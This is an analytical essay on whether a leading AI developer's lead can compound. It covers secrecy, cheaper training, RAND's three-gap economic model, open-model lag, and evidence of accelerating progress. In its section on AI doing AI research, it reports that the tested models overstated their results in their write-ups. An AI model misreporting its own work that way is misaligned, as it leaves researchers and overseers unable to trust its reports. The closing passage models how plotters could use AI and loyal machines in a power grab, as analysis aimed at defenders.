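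Kokotajlo argued that a leading project could extend its lead just by keeping more of its discoveries private than its rivals do, because it could also use everything they published. He was answering the usual objection that the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose nine rivals each make 10 discoveries a year and publish half of them, while the leader makes 12 and publishes none. After five years, the leader can use 285 discoveries, 60 of its own and 225 that its rivals published, while each rival can use only 250. The leader has made less than an eighth of all the discoveries, but its advantage grows by seven discoveries a year. If it also published half of its discoveries, its advantage would grow by only one a year.

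Leaks can shrink a lead, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their present rate even if research became a hundred times faster. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought it would be easier to keep secrets within an AI project than across an entire economy.

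This is an argument by analogy, and Kokotajlo said he was not very confident in it. In his example, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he mistakenly equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. At ten to a hundred times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, so it matches the 30-year lead only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. However, taking over one country requires much less than dominating the world, so a shorter lead could be enough.

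Followers could also form a coalition and stop sharing their research with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive advantage. Defenders would have less reason to worry about that if the coalition had many members and none could use its AI alone.

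### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

AI abilities spread even without leaks, because they become cheaper to reproduce. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They call one result of falling costs the access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The other is the performance effect, in which everyone gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore reach abilities that nobody had before, even as others catch up to their earlier ones.

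The computing power a language model needs to reach a given performance is also falling quickly. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, imply that better methods cut it to between a third and a quarter of its previous level each year. Some of these gains are open to anyone. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

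If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a follower that can spend a tenth as much as the leader reaches it 2.1 years later. If the leader then triples its spending and the follower's stays the same, the delay grows to 3.1 years. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others and can afford to hire the researchers who find new methods. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023.

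By the same arithmetic, China, with about a seventh of America's AI computing capacity, would be about 1.8 years behind. The best Chinese open models trail by much less than that. The comparison is crude, because a country's stock of chips is not one company's training budget. Still, it suggests that followers benefit from more than falling costs. They may also hire people from the leaders, find the same methods independently or learn from the leaders' models.

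The value of a lead also depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up wherever performance has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Near a ceiling, the biggest investors could still run more copies of their AI. In direct competition, such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading, even a small advantage can bring a disproportionate reward.

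### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

A model from RAND, an American research organisation, gives exact conditions for a lead to close or grow. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, considers two economies, a leader and a follower, in a future where AI can do any job a person can. The model tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is.
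- The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely their economies use it.
- The hardware gap, h, is the difference in how much equipment they have to run it.

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The leader gets a head start of between 3 and 24 months, which then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

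- x changes by λx·x, plus β times z or h, whichever is smaller.
- z changes by λz·z + ρ·x, minus a penalty if z is larger than h.
- h changes by λh·h, plus μ times the gap in income.

Each λ describes how the size of a gap affects its own growth. It is negative if the gap tends to close, for instance because followers copy the leader. With λx at −0.14 and no other influences, the technology gap halves every five years. A positive λx means the leader's better AI speeds up its own research enough to widen the gap further.

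The other constants link the gaps. β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it widely, ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ measures the extent to which extra income turns into extra hardware.

If hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, a technology gap of 1 leads to a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. That deployment gap pushes the technology gap up by βρ/|λz| a year, while copying pulls it down by |λx|. The gaps therefore widen if

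βρ > λxλz

The right-hand side is positive because it multiplies two negative numbers. If hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI more widely until it has turned income into equipment. When investment responds quickly to income, the same reasoning gives

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates the model with several imagined futures. In the "development flywheel", learning from use is strong. In the "scaling wall", copying is rapid and there is little learning. The "stable gap" falls between the two.

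| Case | Hardware | Left-hand side | Right-hand side | Gaps in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | Plentiful | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Widen |
| Scaling wall | Plentiful | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Close |
| Stable gap | Scarce | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 | Close slowly |
| Stable gap | Plentiful | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Widen |

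The flywheel case shows that a lead can compound even if followers copy quickly and AI doesn't speed up AI research. The leader only has to learn faster from using its AI than followers can copy what it has learned.

In the stable-gap case with scarce hardware, the gaps eventually halve about every 32 years, so they look almost constant over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. With plentiful hardware, the same constants make the gaps grow. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back, but it can also protect the lead if the leader's profits buy new capacity much faster than anyone else's.

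### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with constants chosen at random from wide ranges. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across different head starts and speeds of investment.

| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gaps tend to close | 20–24% |
| The gaps tend to widen, but the leader is less than 100 times as rich | 16–38% |
| The leader is at least 100 times as rich | 39–62% |

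If a leader had a hundred times the follower's income and invested 10% of it in hardware, that investment would be ten times the follower's entire income. A longer head start made a gap this large more common, but it hardly changed the share of runs in which the gaps tended to close.

In the middle row, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. That gap would grow if nothing changed, but it might matter little to anyone planning for the next decade.

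In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, technology was self-reinforcing (λx was positive). In 80 of the other 82, the leader reached that gap mainly by reinvesting its income in hardware. The self-reinforcing runs took about ten years on average to reach it, and the others usually took longer.

These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma sampled, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs got a positive value, which automatically satisfies the first condition. Among the remaining runs, more than half tended towards equality and about one in 18 reached a hundredfold gap.

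The upper limit of 0.50 is largely a guess. It assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite copying. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and about 41% of runs would have self-reinforcing technology.

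Sytsma also tested policies a follower could use once the leader was already five times as rich. Denial combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and hardware investment. Containment limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other causes |
|---|---|---|
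| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large. Late action usually works against a leader that depends on reinvesting its income and usually fails against one whose AI is improving itself. Acting earlier helps against the self-improving AI, but strong denial still prevents a hundredfold gap only about a quarter of the time.

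Sytsma's model should be applied to a power grab with care, because it covers whole economies over 20 years and a coup can be over in two days. The model also keeps its parameters fixed and leaves out alliances and the ways institutions might respond. A foreign government could restrict chip exports to a country whose leader was seizing power, but that country's own courts and newspapers would have to rely on domestic measures, such as persuading cloud companies to stop serving the plotters.

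### The case for a steady lag

The lead over open models seems to have held rather than compounded. Astral Codex Ten put it at about six months and expected it to stay there. In cybersecurity it has narrowed, from AISI's estimate of six to ten months in 2025 to about four to seven months in July 2026. The latest broad estimate is three months, which gives no sign that the lead is growing.

One reason may be that followers learn from the leaders' models. A follower that trains its model on a stronger model's answers gains some of the leader's ability without repeating all of the leader's research. In RAND's model, such copying makes λx more negative. It can keep a follower close behind but helps it much less to overtake the leader.

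A dominant actor could stop most of this copying if it stopped selling access to its best models. Kokotajlo expected something similar in 2019, when he imagined the leading companies "going quiet" while still using everyone else's published research. Today's companies keep many methods secret but sell their models, so the present lag is a poor guide to how fast abilities would spread once a leader had more to gain from secrecy than from sales.

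Defenders who have downloaded a model can't easily keep up with the leader by themselves. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that people with open weights can use the model but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. They can adapt it to a particular job, but making a much better general model takes researchers, data and a lot of computing power. If nobody published a better model, defenders would fall another year behind each year the leader advanced.

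The lag between open and frontier models is measured in months, so it could stay the same while the gap in ability grew. Whether open models are holding their position therefore depends on whether frontier progress has sped up.

### Has progress started to accelerate?

The strongest recent evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

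*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

AI-assisted research could produce such a change. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce a sharp improvement without AI contributing to AI research.

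The longer record fits this account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then began to improve rapidly with GPT-5.3. It also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that this pattern is an artefact of measurement. The post describes this as doubtful but possible, since OpenAI's text sample was small.

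Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. That 22-point difference is twice the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity in October.

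Broader measures show a less dramatic change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers were trying in early December to explain why two capability indexes showed no break like the one in the loss data. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

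Such a change can happen once and not recur. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined the leading companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI were continuously speeding up its own development, a company's progress should keep accelerating, but each company's progress seems to have sped up once and then continued at a roughly steady pace. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up came from applying the same kind of training later, which would make it an example of followers catching up. The data are sparse, though, and two companies are too few to settle the question.

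Progress has therefore accelerated on several measures, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Faster progress at OpenAI also doesn't show that its lead is growing, because open models stayed within a few months of the public frontier during the same period, which means their developers were speeding up too.

### Can AI do AI research?

AI can keep accelerating its own progress only if it speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes four and a half months, and under this formula, capability would double an unlimited number of times within two years. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times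 as fast, every doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and progress slows down.

The best direct test suggests that AI can't yet do this kind of research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

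This is evidence against rapid self-improvement by the models Epoch AI tested. It is weaker evidence about the near future, because the experiment used only one invention as its target and companies have stronger unreleased models. An AI that can't invent a training method may still save researchers a lot of time.

Anthropic has reported that its staff add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. It is plausible that productivity rose less than code output, because writing code is only part of research. An experiment that takes a week to run on the available chips still takes a week if AI writes its code in a minute.

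A company can also gain from such tools without increasing its lead. If all developers can buy AI that doubles their researchers' productivity, their relative positions stay about the same. The leader's advantage compounds if its unreleased tools are much better than those it sells, or if it has far more chips to test the resulting ideas on. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, noting that the largest investors could run more automated researchers, and more capable ones, than anyone else.

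### A growing gap and a growing disadvantage

Even if a lead compounds, defenders don't fall equally far behind on every task. Checking whether a signature is valid doesn't get harder when the attacker's lead grows from six months to six years. If a modest AI adviser already gives an official almost all the protection that a frontier model could, a wider gap in ability reduces that protection very little. An attacker could change this by finding a new line of attack, such as a way to forge the signatures, and a larger lead makes that more likely. Otherwise, on tasks where a stronger model would add little protection, a compounding lead helps the attacker only through the extra resources and force it brings.

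A lead can still matter through wealth after tasks have reached saturation. Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that one country could dominate others through faster economic growth alone, as Sytsma notes. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After about 14 years, it would produce 90% of the world's output. It could then buy far more drones and chips than everyone else combined, even if other countries had AI of the same quality.

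If military strength follows income and the ratio form applies with m at 1, a defender wins 17% of the time against a fivefold advantage and 1% of the time against a hundredfold advantage. Sytsma cautions that economic dominance isn't the same as the power to coerce, which also depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices. A nuclear-armed country might still deter a richer rival.

Growth at home helps a plotter only if the plotter controls the resources it produces. A president could direct military spending, and a company could own the factories that make robots. Either could then replace the people whose refusal would have stopped a power grab. In the earlier example, where 30% of the people in key posts would have to refuse and the cost of refusing is 0.6, refusal fails once loyal machines fill more than a quarter of those posts. If machines fill 5% now and their share doubles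 every year, they pass that limit in the third year, however good the defenders' AI is. A legislature could prevent this by restricting the purchases in the first year, and it could review the contracts without frontier AI.
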